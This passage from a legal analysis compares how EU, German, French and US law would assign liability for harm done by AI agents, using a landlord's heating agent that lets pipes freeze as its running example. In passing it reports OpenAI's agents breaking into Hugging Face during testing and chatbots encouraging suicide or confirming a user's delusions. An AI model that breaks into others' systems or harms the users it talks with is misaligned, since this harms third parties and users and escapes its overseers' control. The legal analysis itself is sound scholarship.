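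Belgium doubted that the monitoring duty would help, because monitoring normally starts after the system has produced its output, and a deployer could easily show that monitoring would not have changed that output. This criticism is fair for a system that makes a single decision, such as rejecting a loan application, but an agent keeps acting. If nobody at the letting company noticed at eleven that the heating was off, the failure to monitor may explain why it was still off at four in the morning.

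Even for a high-risk system, the court could not apply the presumption if the defendant showed that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the link herself. The Commission hoped that this would encourage firms to keep good records and hand them over. France pointed out that a claimant might get access to an expert whose findings were inconclusive, and could then neither prove the link nor rely on the presumption.

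For all other systems, which probably include most office and household agents, the presumption applied only if the court considered it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove the link. Belgium asked why these victims should get less protection, since a system's risk category has little to do with how hard it is to prove what the system did. The presumption applied to private individuals using an AI system for their own purposes only if they had materially interfered with its operation, or had failed to set its operating conditions when required and able to. In every case the defendant could rebut the presumption, for example by showing that its fault could not have caused the damage.

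The proposal also excluded damage that a person caused after taking an AI system's advice. Belgium cited the legal scholar Philipp Hacker's warning that firms could escape the rules by having people rubber-stamp whatever the machine recommended. Many firms require a person to approve an agent's riskier actions, so the exclusion could have mattered a lot. If a caretaker clicks "approve" on forty suggestions a day without reading them, it is hard to say he makes the decisions. Kullas and Harta thought courts would look at what happens in practice, based on a 2023 judgment in which the Court of Justice treated a credit score as an automated decision because of its key role in banks' lending.

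### Why the Commission withdrew it

The Commission announced on 11 February 2025 that it intended to withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive. *Anhang zum Arbeitsprogramm der Europäischen Kommission für 2025* (2025), the annex to its work programme, gives the reason as "No foreseeable agreement" and says the Commission would assess whether to make another proposal or try a different approach. The Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July and published it on 6 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Withdrawal of Commission proposals* (2025).

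The announcement came shortly after a summit in Paris at which US Vice President JD Vance criticised European AI regulation. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) accepts that American opposition may have contributed, but notes that the proposal's prospects were already poor. The governments' comments support this. France recalled that in May 2024 most member states had already expressed major reservations about continuing the negotiations.

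In October of that year Hungary, which was chairing the Council's meetings, tried to save the proposal by simplifying it. The Council of the EU's *Presidency Discussion Paper on the AI Liability Directive Proposal* (2024) removed the distinction between high-risk and other systems, the lists of AI Act breaches and most of the conditions for the presumption. Claimants would still have had to prove that the system's output caused the damage. But Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *EU countries voice opposition to draft European AI Liability Directive* that, at the meeting on 11 November, a large share of governments saw no added value in the directive, and France, Italy and Denmark pushed hardest for it to be dropped.

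Among the directive's opponents, France considered its existing law adequate and the new rules so complex that they might hinder fair compensation. Czechia said the need for such rules was hard to judge before there had been any cases. It also feared that claimants would overlook Czech strict liability rules that are better for them. Denmark wanted the directive to cover only high-risk systems, because otherwise suppliers of harmless ones would feel pressure to pay for the same safeguards. Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* quotes an unnamed Liberal MEP who had heard from many stakeholders that there was "no known case" outside the current rules.

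The lack of known cases is weak evidence, because it might mean either that existing law works or that victims who cannot prove anything do not sue. Denmark's objection is stronger, although the proposal created no new safety duties and a firm that had taken proper care would not have been at fault.

In 2022 the Commission argued mainly that 27 different liability laws were bad for trade. It estimated that common rules would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market. Axel Voss, the German conservative steering the proposal through Parliament, also argued for harmonisation on these grounds. IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technology, argued in 2025 that the directive would itself have led to fragmented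 rules. She had a point, because the proposal set only a minimum and left each country to define fault. The industry association Insurance Europe likewise expected claimants to keep shopping for the most favourable courts (*Updated key messages on AILD*).

Still, withdrawing the proposal left the differences between national rules in place, and governments' comments show how large they are. In France a judge can order evidence before a lawsuit starts. Denmark allows this in certain circumstances, and Czechia only in competition cases. Belgium has no such procedure. Kullas and Harta questioned whether the EU had the power to harmonise these rules, arguing that rules on proof may affect a firm's profits but do not stop it selling across borders.

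Parliament had not reached a position when the Commission withdrew the proposal. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a chronology of the proposal, Voss planned a draft report for June 2025 and a final vote in February 2026. But in May 2025 the committee on the internal market called the directive premature and unnecessary and recommended rejecting it.

### The calls for a new act in 2026

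Commissioner Jozef Síkela defended the directive's withdrawal on 22 October 2026, when Parliament debated the global governance of AI. He said the Commission had supported the directive, but "there was a big reluctance by the Council to take this forward". He added that the AI Act and the revised product rules already cover certain aspects of liability (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*).

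Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal a big mistake and urged the Commission to bring the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said everyone expects the maker of a phone charger that explodes to pay, and compared AI companies with that maker. She wants a liability act that also covers the development and testing of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, said the Greens and Socialists were living on a different planet if they wanted more regulation while European developers fell behind American and Chinese ones. In her view, the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

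Parts of the AI Act are not yet in force, and even when they are, they will not entitle victims to compensation. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the act, made this point to Soares's publication in an earlier interview. Regulators can fine a company, but its victims still struggle to prove fault and causation. Kokalari's worry about competitiveness is harder to assess. A European liability law would normally apply to damage in Europe wherever the developer is based, so it would also cover American and Chinese firms selling there. However, small European firms might find the legal costs harder to bear.

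The phone charger is a better argument for the product rules than for a new act, because those rules already make manufacturers liable for defective software. Accidents during testing make a stronger case for new legislation. The debate followed an incident in July in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, said that several MEPs see gaps in the law when large companies' experiments cause harm. If a similar accident happened in Europe, a company harmed by it could not use the product rules, and the developer could argue that it had never put the model on the market. The victim would have to rely on national fault law and show what the developer did wrong in its own laboratory.

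A revived directive would help in such a case only if it differed from the 2022 version, which would have left the victim to prove fault. Article 3 of that version would also have given the victim no right to disclosure unless the model counted as high-risk. In late October 2026 the Commission had still not proposed a replacement.

### Germany: fault, with exceptions

Under Section 823 of the German Civil Code, a person who culpably injures someone else or damages their property must pay compensation. The rule generally does not cover pure financial loss. The claimant must fully prove the breach of duty, the fault and the causal link. A firm that controls a source of danger must take reasonable precautions to protect others, so a deployer could be at fault for choosing an unsuitable agent, giving it too much power or failing to check on it.

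One way German courts soften the burden is by letting the claimant rely on prima facie evidence when events follow a typical pattern. For example, a driver who runs into the car in front was probably not paying attention. To rebut this, the defendant only has to establish facts that make a different explanation a serious possibility, and the claimant then needs full proof again. This works for familiar accidents, but most things that agents do have no typical pattern yet.

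The other relief applies when the defendant knows the facts, the claimant has no way of knowing them, and the defendant could reasonably be expected to explain. The defendant then cannot simply deny the claim and has to give its own account. If it refuses, the court can treat the claimant's version as admitted. This could force a deployer to describe its agent's settings. The burden of persuasion does not shift, so a detailed and plausible account may leave the claimant no closer to proving her case.

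Germany has no general strict liability for things in one's keeping, only separate rules for particular dangers, such as motor vehicles, animals and collapsing buildings. Operators of water or gas pipes are strictly liable, except when a pipe inside a building causes damage in that same building.

Replacing a human caretaker with an agent can make a claim harder to win. If an employee carelessly damages someone's property at work, Section 831 presumes that the employer was careless in choosing or supervising him, and the employer has to prove otherwise. In contract, Section 278 makes a firm responsible for the fault of the people it uses to perform its obligations. Both sections concern people, and although some German scholars would extend them to autonomous software by analogy, a claimant cannot count on a court agreeing.

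### France: liability for things in one's keeping

France also has a general fault rule, in Article 1240 of its Civil Code, and the French government's comments describe how a judge can help a claimant prove her case. Before a trial, a party with a legitimate reason can ask for an order to secure evidence, sometimes without warning the other side. During a trial, the judge can order a party or a third party to produce a document and impose a financial penalty for delay. If direct proof is difficult but several pieces of evidence support the same conclusion, the judge may presume the unproven fact. The judge has discretion over all of these measures, whereas the withdrawn directive would have required courts to apply its presumption once the claimant met the conditions.

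French law differs most from German law in Article 1242, which makes people liable for damage caused by things in their keeping. The keeper is the person who has the use, direction and control of the thing. In *Jand'heur* (1930), France's highest civil court held that the keeper cannot escape liability by proving that he was not at fault, and must instead show an outside cause that he could neither foresee nor prevent. Courts presume that a moving object played a part in the damage if it hit the victim or her property. If the object was stationary, she must show that it was in an abnormal position or condition.

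This can make the agent almost irrelevant. Suppose the flat is in Lyon and a friend of the tenant had left a cello there. The friend can argue that the water and the burst pipe were in the letting company's keeping, without knowing whether an agent, a caretaker or a broken boiler let the building freeze. The company might reply that the tenant was the pipe's keeper, but that is hard to argue if the pipe ran behind the wall and only the company's plumber could reach it.

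It is much less clear how the rule applies to an agent that deletes a stranger's files, because lawyers disagree about whether software is a "thing" in this sense. It is also unclear whether the deployer controls an agent whose model a lab can change overnight. The tenant herself could not use Article 1242 against her landlord, because French law does not let someone with a contract claim choose tort instead. She would rely on the lease, under which a landlord must compensate a tenant for losses from defects in the property, even defects the landlord did not know about.

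### The tenant against the letting company

If the flat were back in Germany and the withdrawn directive were law, the tenant would gain less than one might expect, because Article 3 would probably give her no right to the company's settings. Article 3 covers only high-risk systems. The AI Act's high-risk list includes safety components in the supply of heating, but an agent that reduces the fuel bill of one block of flats is probably not one of them.

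To use the presumption in Article 4, she would have had to convince the court that the causal link was excessively difficult to prove. She would also have had to prove that the company was at fault, perhaps because it let the agent shut off the heating with no minimum temperature, and that the agent's command led to the burst pipe, even though the company had deleted the log that recorded the command. The directive would have saved her only from explaining why an agent with those settings turned off the heating, which is probably the easiest part of her case.

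Without the directive, the claimant can base her case on the cold rather than on the agent's behaviour. Every radiator in the building was off during a hard frost and a pipe burst. A German court may well accept the burst as a typical result of inadequate heating. The company could try to undermine that inference with a plumber's evidence that the pipe was badly corroded. It could also argue that the boiler had failed without warning. In a tort claim she has to prove that the company was at fault, so she loses if the court cannot decide whether the cause was a careless setting or an unforeseeable breakdown.

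Her lease puts her in a better position. German law lets her sue in both contract and tort, and a landlord has to keep a flat properly heated in winter. Once it is clear that the damage was caused in the part of the building the landlord controls, the landlord generally has to prove that it was not at fault. The boiler, the pipe and the agent are all in that part, so the company would have to show that the heating failed despite proper care, or that the tenant caused the damage, for instance by leaving a window open all night. The deleted log might have been its best evidence. If the agent was already running the heating without a minimum temperature when she signed the lease, she could also argue that the flat was defective from the beginning. A landlord is liable for such a defect without fault, though many standard leases exclude this liability.

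The withdrawn directive applied only to claims outside contract, so it would not have affected any of this. It would have mattered more to the friend with the cello, who has no lease with the company. In Germany she has to prove that the company was at fault. If the evidence about the boiler is evenly balanced, nobody pays for the cello unless she can prove that the agent was defective and recover from the vendor.

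## What must a claimant prove in a US negligence case?

To win a negligence claim against the letting company in the United States, the friend with the cello would have to prove that the company owed her a duty of care, that it breached that duty, that the breach caused the damage, and that the damage was worth what she says. She carries both the burden of production and the burden of persuasion on all four points. But the standard of proof is lower than in Germany, and American disclosure rules give her a better chance of getting the company's records.

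A claimant who meets the burden of production gets her case to a jury, and a firm that cannot have the case dismissed has a strong reason to settle.

Whether a duty exists is mostly a question of law for the judge. The duty is seldom disputed when someone suffers injury or property damage, but negligence law imposes a duty to avoid purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan points out that if a lab carelessly releases a sales agent that defrauds a customer, the customer has no negligence claim against the lab under current law. He wants courts to recognise a duty of care against releasing agents that do what would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it. Until courts recognise that duty, easier rules of proof won't help the defrauded customer.

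Where there is a duty, four established doctrines can lighten the rest of the burden. Ramakrishnan has proposed a fifth.

| Doctrine | What the claimant shows | What it helps to prove | Burden that moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Res ipsa loquitur | The accident is of a kind that usually results from negligence like the defendant's | Breach | Production |
| Negligence per se | The defendant broke a safety law meant to prevent this kind of accident | Breach | Varies by state; in California, persuasion on whether the defendant had an excuse |
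| Heeding presumption | The defendant failed to give a necessary warning | Causation | Usually production |
| Causal-link rule | The defendant's negligence raised the risk of the kind of accident that happened | Causation | Production |
| Behavioural malfunction (proposed) | An AI model behaved in a clearly flawed way | Breach | Production, or persuasion in a stronger version |

### Accidents that suggest negligence

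The doctrine of res ipsa loquitur, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself", comes from *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), an English case in which a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a passer-by. The owner argued that nobody had direct evidence of carelessness. The judges held that the accident was itself evidence, since barrels do not normally fall out of well-run warehouses. According to Casey (2020), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, virtually every American state now accepts the doctrine, though South Carolina does not.

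In most states the jury may infer negligence from the accident but does not have to. The claimant has met her burden of production but keeps the burden of persuasion. In California, under section 646 of the Evidence Code, the jury must presume negligence if the defendant offers no evidence of its own. If the defendant does offer evidence, the jury weighs all the evidence, and the claimant still loses if the jury cannot decide whether the defendant was negligent.

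The two main versions of the test come from the Restatements, in which the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarises the case law. Section 328D of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965) requires the claimant to rule out other responsible causes sufficiently. Claimants usually do this by showing that the defendant alone controlled the thing that caused the harm, and lawyers associate the section with this "exclusive control". Under section 17 of the third Restatement's volume on physical and emotional harm (2010), the accident must be one that "ordinarily happens" because a member of a particular group, such as landlords, was negligent, and the defendant must be the relevant member of that group.

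Exclusive control is hard to prove when an agent causes harm. The letting company chose the settings, the vendor could update the software at any time, and the lab could change the model, so each can say that it did not have sole control. Ramakrishnan instead objects that control does little to separate careless developers from careful ones. He prefers the newer version, though he thinks judges would need more guidance on which kinds of model behaviour meet it.

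The versions also differ in what they require of the accident. Under section 328D, it must be of a kind that ordinarily does not occur without negligence. Read literally, that can be true of an accident that mostly happens to careful people. Suppose careful landlords run 9,000 buildings and careless ones run 1,000. In a cold winter, pipes freeze in one in 300 of the careful landlords' buildings and one in 100 of the careless landlords'. That makes 30 frozen buildings with careful landlords and 10 with careless ones, so the share that results from carelessness is at most

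10 / (30 + 10) = 25%

In this example, pipes rarely freeze without negligence, yet most of the freezes that do occur involve no negligence. Under the 2010 wording, the court avoids this problem by considering what usually causes such accidents. Judges and juries normally decide this from common experience, and people have far more experience with barrels than with AI agents.

### An unconscious patient and a room full of defendants

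The plaintiff in *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944) woke from an appendix operation with shoulder pain and later lost much of the use of his arm. Because he had been unconscious, he could not tell which of the doctors and nurses had hurt him. The California Supreme Court held that everyone who had controlled his body, or the equipment that might have injured him, had to answer the inference of negligence by explaining what they had done.

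Formally, this moved only the burden of production, but in practice testimony that left the injury unexplained was not enough. At the retrial, the doctors and nurses who had been present testified that they saw nothing that could have caused the injury. The judge still found against the defendants, and an appeal court upheld his decision in 1949.

The ruling is attractive for accidents with agents, because the victim is often as ignorant as Ybarra was and several firms may share the relevant knowledge. It is also harsh, because some of Ybarra's defendants had probably done nothing wrong. In *Summers v. Tice*, a later California case about two hunters, both defendants had been careless. Later courts have mostly confined *Ybarra* to medical cases, in which the defendants worked together and had all taken on the care of a helpless patient. A letting company, a vendor and a lab have contracts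 with one another, but they did not work side by side, and the lab may not know that the tenant exists.

### Robots that leave a record

Casey compares a robot's software to the warehouse in *Byrne v. Boadle*, where nobody could see what had happened inside and the court did not need to know. Claimants have already relied on res ipsa in cases about an airliner's autopilot, a surgical robot and a factory robot that killed a worker.

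In Casey's version, investigators first check the robot's recordings for carelessness by the people involved, such as a driver running into the back of a stationary robot car. If they find none, they infer that the robot was at fault. If the recordings don't show what caused the accident, the accident itself is enough to get the victim's case to a jury, unless her own negligence was solely responsible. The manufacturer then has to produce evidence that clears it or risk losing. Casey expects this to bring out information that only the manufacturer has.

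Casey's evidence comes from California, where firms testing autonomous vehicles must report every collision. They reported at least 120 between 2014 and September 2018, and in 86 of these a vehicle was driving itself. Casey writes that investigators could assign blame in every case without examining the software, and that they blamed the automated system in two of the 86.

These figures show that good recordings can settle who was at fault in a traffic accident. They give much weaker support for relying on the res ipsa inference when recordings are missing, and when Casey wrote, no one had explicitly used res ipsa to assign fault for an automated vehicle. The firms also wrote the collision reports themselves. Road accidents are an unusually easy case because traffic rules settle in advance who should have stopped, and a car's sensors record the other driver's mistakes as well as the car's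 own. No comparable rules exist for most of what office and household agents do.

### Breaking a safety law

A claimant can sometimes show that a firm was negligent without arguing about what a reasonable firm would have done. Under the doctrine of negligence per se, someone who breaks a safety law without an excuse is negligent if the law was meant to protect people like the claimant from the kind of accident that happened.

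The classic case is *Martin v. Herzog* (1920). A car hit a buggy at night in New York State and killed the buggy's driver. The buggy had no lights, although the law required them. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that the unexcused violation was negligence in itself, and that the jury could not treat it as harmless. The rule worked against the claimant because the buggy's driver was her husband.

The claimant still has to persuade the jury that the defendant broke the law. States differ on the effect of proving this. Under section 669 of California's Evidence Code, the court then presumes negligence, and the defendant must persuade the jury that it did what a sensible person trying to obey the law would have done.

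The doctrine needs a suitable law, and there are few for agents. According to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*, a privacy group's survey of new statutes, California now requires developers of the largest AI models to publish safety protocols and report critical incidents. A claimant would struggle to show that this law was meant to prevent frozen pipes.

### An overdose and the causal-link rule

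A claimant who proves breach must also prove that it caused the harm. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability for AI developers, thinks this requirement will defeat many claims. Suppose a lab carelessly skips a round of safety tests and its model then gives someone dangerous advice. The victim has to show that the tests would have prevented the injury, for instance because the lab would have found the problem and added a safeguard. That may be very hard to prove when the model is opaque.

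Ramakrishnan replies that courts have relaxed the rules for this difficulty before, for example through the heeding presumption. If a manufacturer fails to warn of a danger, the victim has to show that she would have acted on a warning she never saw. Many courts presume that she would have, as in *Payne v. Soft Sheen Products* (1985), a Washington, D.C., case against a maker of hair products. In Ramakrishnan's account, the presumption lowers the burden of production, so a claimant can reach the jury with fairly weak evidence of causation. The manufacturer can still show that this particular person ignored warnings. California's courts have not adopted the presumption. In a state that has, a vendor that never told its customers to set a minimum temperature could face the presumption that the letting company would have set one.

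A more general rule appears in Judge Guido Calabresi's opinion in *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998). In February 1989, a naval hospital in Connecticut gave Patricia Zuchowicz a prescription for 1,600 milligrams a day of Danocrine, an endometriosis drug. This was twice the approved maximum. She took that dose for a month and the maximum dose for about two more. That October, doctors diagnosed her with primary pulmonary hypertension, a fatal lung disease so rare that a national registry had recorded only 197 cases in several years. She died at the end of 1991, a month after giving birth.

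The government admitted that its staff had been negligent and contested only causation. Almost nobody had ever taken such a dose, so there were no statistics to consult. A lung specialist who had treated her testified that Danocrine had made her ill, based on the timing of her symptoms and on having ruled out the other known drug-related causes. Her husband, who continued the case after her death, also had to show that the excess was to blame, because a normal dose would not have been negligent.

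Calabresi held that the claimant could prove causation by inference. If an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and such an accident happens, a court may find that the negligence caused it. The negligent party then has to produce evidence that it did not. In *Martin v. Herzog*, for example, evidence of bright street lamps or a full moon might have shown that the missing lights made no difference. Courts used to be stricter. In 1929, a New York court denied compensation for the death of a man found unconscious at the foot of an illegally unlit staircase, because no one could prove that the darkness had made him fall.

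The rule shifts the burden of production. It allowed the trial judge in *Zuchowicz* to find causation, and the judge awarded just over $1 million, but the rule did not require that result. The claimant also relied on the specialist's testimony that the timing pointed to the overdose in particular. Ramakrishnan concedes that Calabresi's wording may be unusually generous to claimants.

But he finds the same tendency elsewhere. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's captain did not try to rescue a sailor who had gone overboard and was last seen more than five hours earlier. No one could say whether a search would have found him alive, yet the court made the shipowner pay in full. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel*, California's highest court even moved the burden of persuasion on causation to the defendant.

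This largely answers Weil where the carelessness is plain. A jury that has read emails about skipped tests will probably not worry much about what the tests would have found. The leniency helps a claimant far less if they cannot prove any carelessness.

### Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine

Ramakrishnan's proposal is meant for that claimant. If she proves that a model malfunctioned, she would not need an expert or an internal document to show that the developer was careless. He offers two definitions of a malfunction that courts could use separately or together. Under the first, the model behaves much as a human agent would, and its conduct would be seriously unlawful and injurious if a person did it, as with a crime or an intentional tort. Under the second, the model violates a clear safety expectation held by its user or third parties. Both would cover a chatbot that encourages a user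 to kill himself, or one that confirms a psychotic man's belief that his mother is plotting to murder him.

He does not claim that such victims would otherwise lose, since behaviour this bad usually leaves evidence of negligence. But finding that evidence costs money, which lowers the settlement a victim can expect and may stop her from suing. Experts are also scarce. Many of the independent specialists who test leading models used to work for the labs, may still own shares in them, and need the labs' permission to access the models.

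The doctrine would only get the claimant's case to a jury, because a malfunction is strong but not conclusive evidence of carelessness. A malfunction suggests that the developer either missed a serious risk that a reasonable precaution would have revealed, or knew of the risk and released the model anyway. A developer that tested thoroughly could persuade the jury that it did neither. Many states already have a similar rule for products that malfunction.

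In a stronger version, the judge would tell the jury to find for the claimant unless the developer proved that it had taken reasonable care. If the jury could not decide whether the developer's testing was adequate, the claimant would win, whereas the developer would win under the first version. The claimant would still have to prove that the model malfunctioned and that the malfunction hurt her.

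One objection to easier proof is that lawsuits would reveal less about a firm's conduct. A claimant who must prove negligence has to search the firm's test reports and internal arguments, and what she finds can damage its reputation and prompt regulators to act. If she only had to prove a malfunction, her lawyer might not look for this evidence. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that bad publicity from lawsuits deters companies more than the payments do, and that private lawsuits have helped bring about car recalls.

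He replies that it is arguably wrong to put an injured person with a good case through extra expense and uncertainty so that the public can learn something. He adds that claimants have other reasons to investigate a firm's conduct, since juries award more for pain and suffering, and may add punitive damages, when the firm has behaved badly. He points to the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after talking to ChatGPT. They allege that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing to one week to launch a day before Google. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly.

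The first reply is persuasive. The example in the second proves less than it seems to, because the Raines' lawyers drafted their complaint under current law, which required them to have evidence of negligence to win. The argument about damages is sound for a death, but a jury is unlikely to award enough for a flat full of wet furniture to pay for months of reading a lab's emails. But few lawyers would do that reading in such a case under current law either, so the public would lose little in small cases.

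### California's AB 316

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants that developed, modified or used AI from arguing in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Maggy Krell, the Assembly member who wrote the bill, called it a "simple but powerful guardrail" in her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

The best-known attempt at such a defence comes from Canada, where Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02. Legislative staff in California knew of no defendant anywhere who had succeeded with it (California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, *AB 316*,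 2025).

TechNet, an industry group, warned that California's AB 316 risked creating strict liability. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied in *AB 316* (2025) that the bill did not change the basis for liability. The California Senate Judiciary Committee confirmed in its own *AB 316* (2025) that claimants must still establish every element of their case. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, regretted that it did not make anything easier to prove.

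TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce also feared that judges would exclude any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. In September 2025 the Senate added a clause to prevent this. The final text, in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, still allows a defendant to present evidence on causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and the fault of others.

That clause leaves the ban with little effect. The Assembly's analysts had expected the bill to stop defendants from arguing that an AI system acted unforeseeably. Under AB 316 as enacted, a vendor may not argue that the agent acted on its own, but it may argue that no reasonable developer could have foreseen what the agent did. A good lawyer will easily make the second argument instead. Firms may not need either argument. Ramakrishnan looked for cases in which an AI developer had defended itself by claiming that a model's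 dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. The developers all said that they had taken reasonable precautions, a defence AB 316 allows.

### The tenant in Truckee

Suppose the flat is in Truckee, a California mountain town with hard winters. The tenant sues the letting company for negligence. The company plainly owed her a duty, and her ruined belongings count as property damage, so she needs to prove breach and causation.

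Res ipsa is her best argument. She can show that every radiator in the building went cold during a hard frost and that a pipe then burst. The company controlled the boiler, the pipe and the agent's settings. If the judge accepts that heating in a block of flats seldom fails this way unless the landlord was careless, the company has to produce evidence. It will argue that the boiler may have broken down without warning, or that the vendor's software was to blame and its own control was therefore not exclusive. AB 316 only prevents the company from claiming that the agent acted alone and that nobody should therefore pay, so it can still make either argument.

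Negligence per se probably won't help her. California landlords must keep heating facilities in good working order, but a sound boiler is still in good working order when somebody has switched it off. Even if the company broke this law, its lawyers would argue that the law is meant to keep tenants warm, not to prevent water damage to their furniture.

The causal-link rule is more useful to her. Running an agent with no minimum temperature is careless precisely because the building might freeze, and the building froze. As in *Zuchowicz*, however, she first has to show without the rule's help that the agent was involved at all, because a minimum temperature would have made no difference if the boiler had broken. If a heating engineer found the boiler working the next morning, the jury can reasonably conclude that the agent turned the heating off, and then that the pipes froze because there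 was no minimum. The company would need evidence to the contrary, such as a plumber's opinion that the pipe was about to fail anyway.

She could try *Ybarra* against the vendor and the lab and ask the court to make all three firms explain themselves. A judge would probably refuse, because she was not their patient and can get any surviving records through ordinary disclosure. She does not have to sue the vendor or the lab to get their records, since an American court can order non-parties to produce documents.

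Ramakrishnan's doctrine would help her more, if a court adopted it. Her case fits the second definition, because tenants clearly expect a heating system to stay on in a frost, though not the first, because turning off the heating to save money is not a crime or an intentional wrong. She could then take her case against the vendor to a jury without an expert on how such agents should be built, but she would still have to persuade the jury that the agent, and not a caretaker or the boiler, turned the heating off.

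If the engineer came a week late and nobody can say whether the boiler was working that night, the jury may find the evidence evenly balanced. The tenant and her friend with the cello then both lose their claims against the letting company.

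## What must a claimant prove in a US product liability case?

The tenant in Truckee could instead bring a product liability claim against the vendor, which may not require her to show carelessness. She would have to prove that the vendor sold or distributed a product, that the product was defective, and that the defect caused her loss.

She cannot bring this claim against the letting company, because it bought the agent and never sold one. In *Peterson v. Superior Court* (1995), California's highest court held that landlords are not strictly liable for defects in the buildings they rent out. She can sue the vendor even though she was never its customer, because the same court has allowed bystanders to sue manufacturers since *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969). Her friend can sue over the cello on the same terms.

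### Is an AI agent a product?

Whether software counts as a product is less clear in American law than under the revised EU directive, which expressly covers it. Section 402A of the second Restatement, which many states follow, gives only tangible examples of products, such as a car, a water heater and a chair. The American Law Institute's later *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) adds other items if their distribution and use closely resemble those of tangible goods. Courts have generally refused to treat ideas and information as products. Software performs tasks but also conveys words and pictures, so it may or may not count as a product.

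The best-known ruling on AI is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of conversations with characters on the Character.AI app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. She complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content and imitated human mannerisms. The company argued that its app was a service rather than a product. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, refused to dismiss the product claims. She held that the app was a product for claims arising from defects in the app, but not for claims arising from ideas or expressions within it.

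On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true, so Conway did not decide whether the app was defective or had caused the death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any trial.

Conway also let the claim against Google go ahead. Under Florida law, a firm that supplies a component is liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm, or if the firm took a substantial part in building the component into the product and this made the product defective. Garcia alleged that Google had done the latter with its models. The lab in the heating case would argue that it only sold the vendor access to a general model and had no part in deciding what the agent could do to a boiler.

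Other courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. Ramakrishnan calls the question unsettled and cites a Missouri appeal court that classified Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product in 2025. In 2023 a federal judge in California let product claims proceed over some features of social media platforms, while a state judge there held that such platforms are not products. In autumn 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing among other things that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

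An agent that controls a boiler should be an easier case than a chatbot. The complaint is about the missing minimum temperature, a design choice of the kind Conway had in mind, and not about an idea the agent expressed. But her ruling applied Florida law and does not bind a court in California.

Product liability also requires a sale or other commercial distribution. Ramakrishnan lists harms that this excludes, such as those caused by a stolen model or one the developer uses only internally. If a lab's unreleased agent breaks into another company's systems, the victim has to sue in negligence. Courts could define distribution more broadly, but he warns of side effects, because everyone in the chain of distribution can be liable for a defective product. A hobbyist who built a free app on an openly released model might then have to pay for the model's defects.

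### Why an agent's mistake is usually a design defect

American law recognises manufacturing defects, design defects and inadequate warnings. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its maker's own design, as when one bottle in a batch has a crack. The claimant does not have to show that the design was flawed, and the maker is liable however careful it was. Software seldom has manufacturing defects because every copy of a version is the same, though a corrupted download might qualify. A claimant could also argue that any agent that freezes a building has departed from what its vendor intended, but by that reasoning every programming error would be a manufacturing defect.

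In a warning claim, the claimant would argue that the vendor never told customers to set a minimum temperature. The vendor can answer that the advice was in the manual. That leaves the design, which includes the model, the built-in instructions and any limits the vendor placed on the agent's commands.

Courts judge designs by two main tests. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, the jury weighs the dangers of the design against its benefits, and the main issue is usually whether the maker could have used a safer design at an acceptable cost.

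States disagree about which test to use and who has to prove what. The 1998 Restatement requires the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. A Texas statute requires something similar. Florida's highest court rejected the Restatement's approach in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015) and kept the consumer-expectations test. California uses both the consumer-expectations test and the risk-utility test, and puts most of the burden on the defendant under the risk-utility test.

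| Route to a defect | What the claimant must show | Who loses if the jury cannot decide whether there was a defect |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer expectations | The product was less safe than ordinary consumers expect | Claimant |
| Risk-utility, 1998 Restatement | A reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk | Claimant |
| Risk-utility, California | The design was a substantial factor in causing the harm | Defendant |
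| Malfunction doctrine | The accident is of a kind that defects usually cause, and other causes do not fully explain it | Claimant |

If the claimant has to offer a safer design, a sensible lawyer would propose a limit in the vendor's ordinary code rather than a change to the model. To show that the lab could have trained a model with better judgement about frost, the claimant would need scarce experts and access to the model. It is far cheaper to show that the vendor could have added a line of code that rejects any command to let a building's temperature fall below 8°C.

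### Barker v. Lull Engineering

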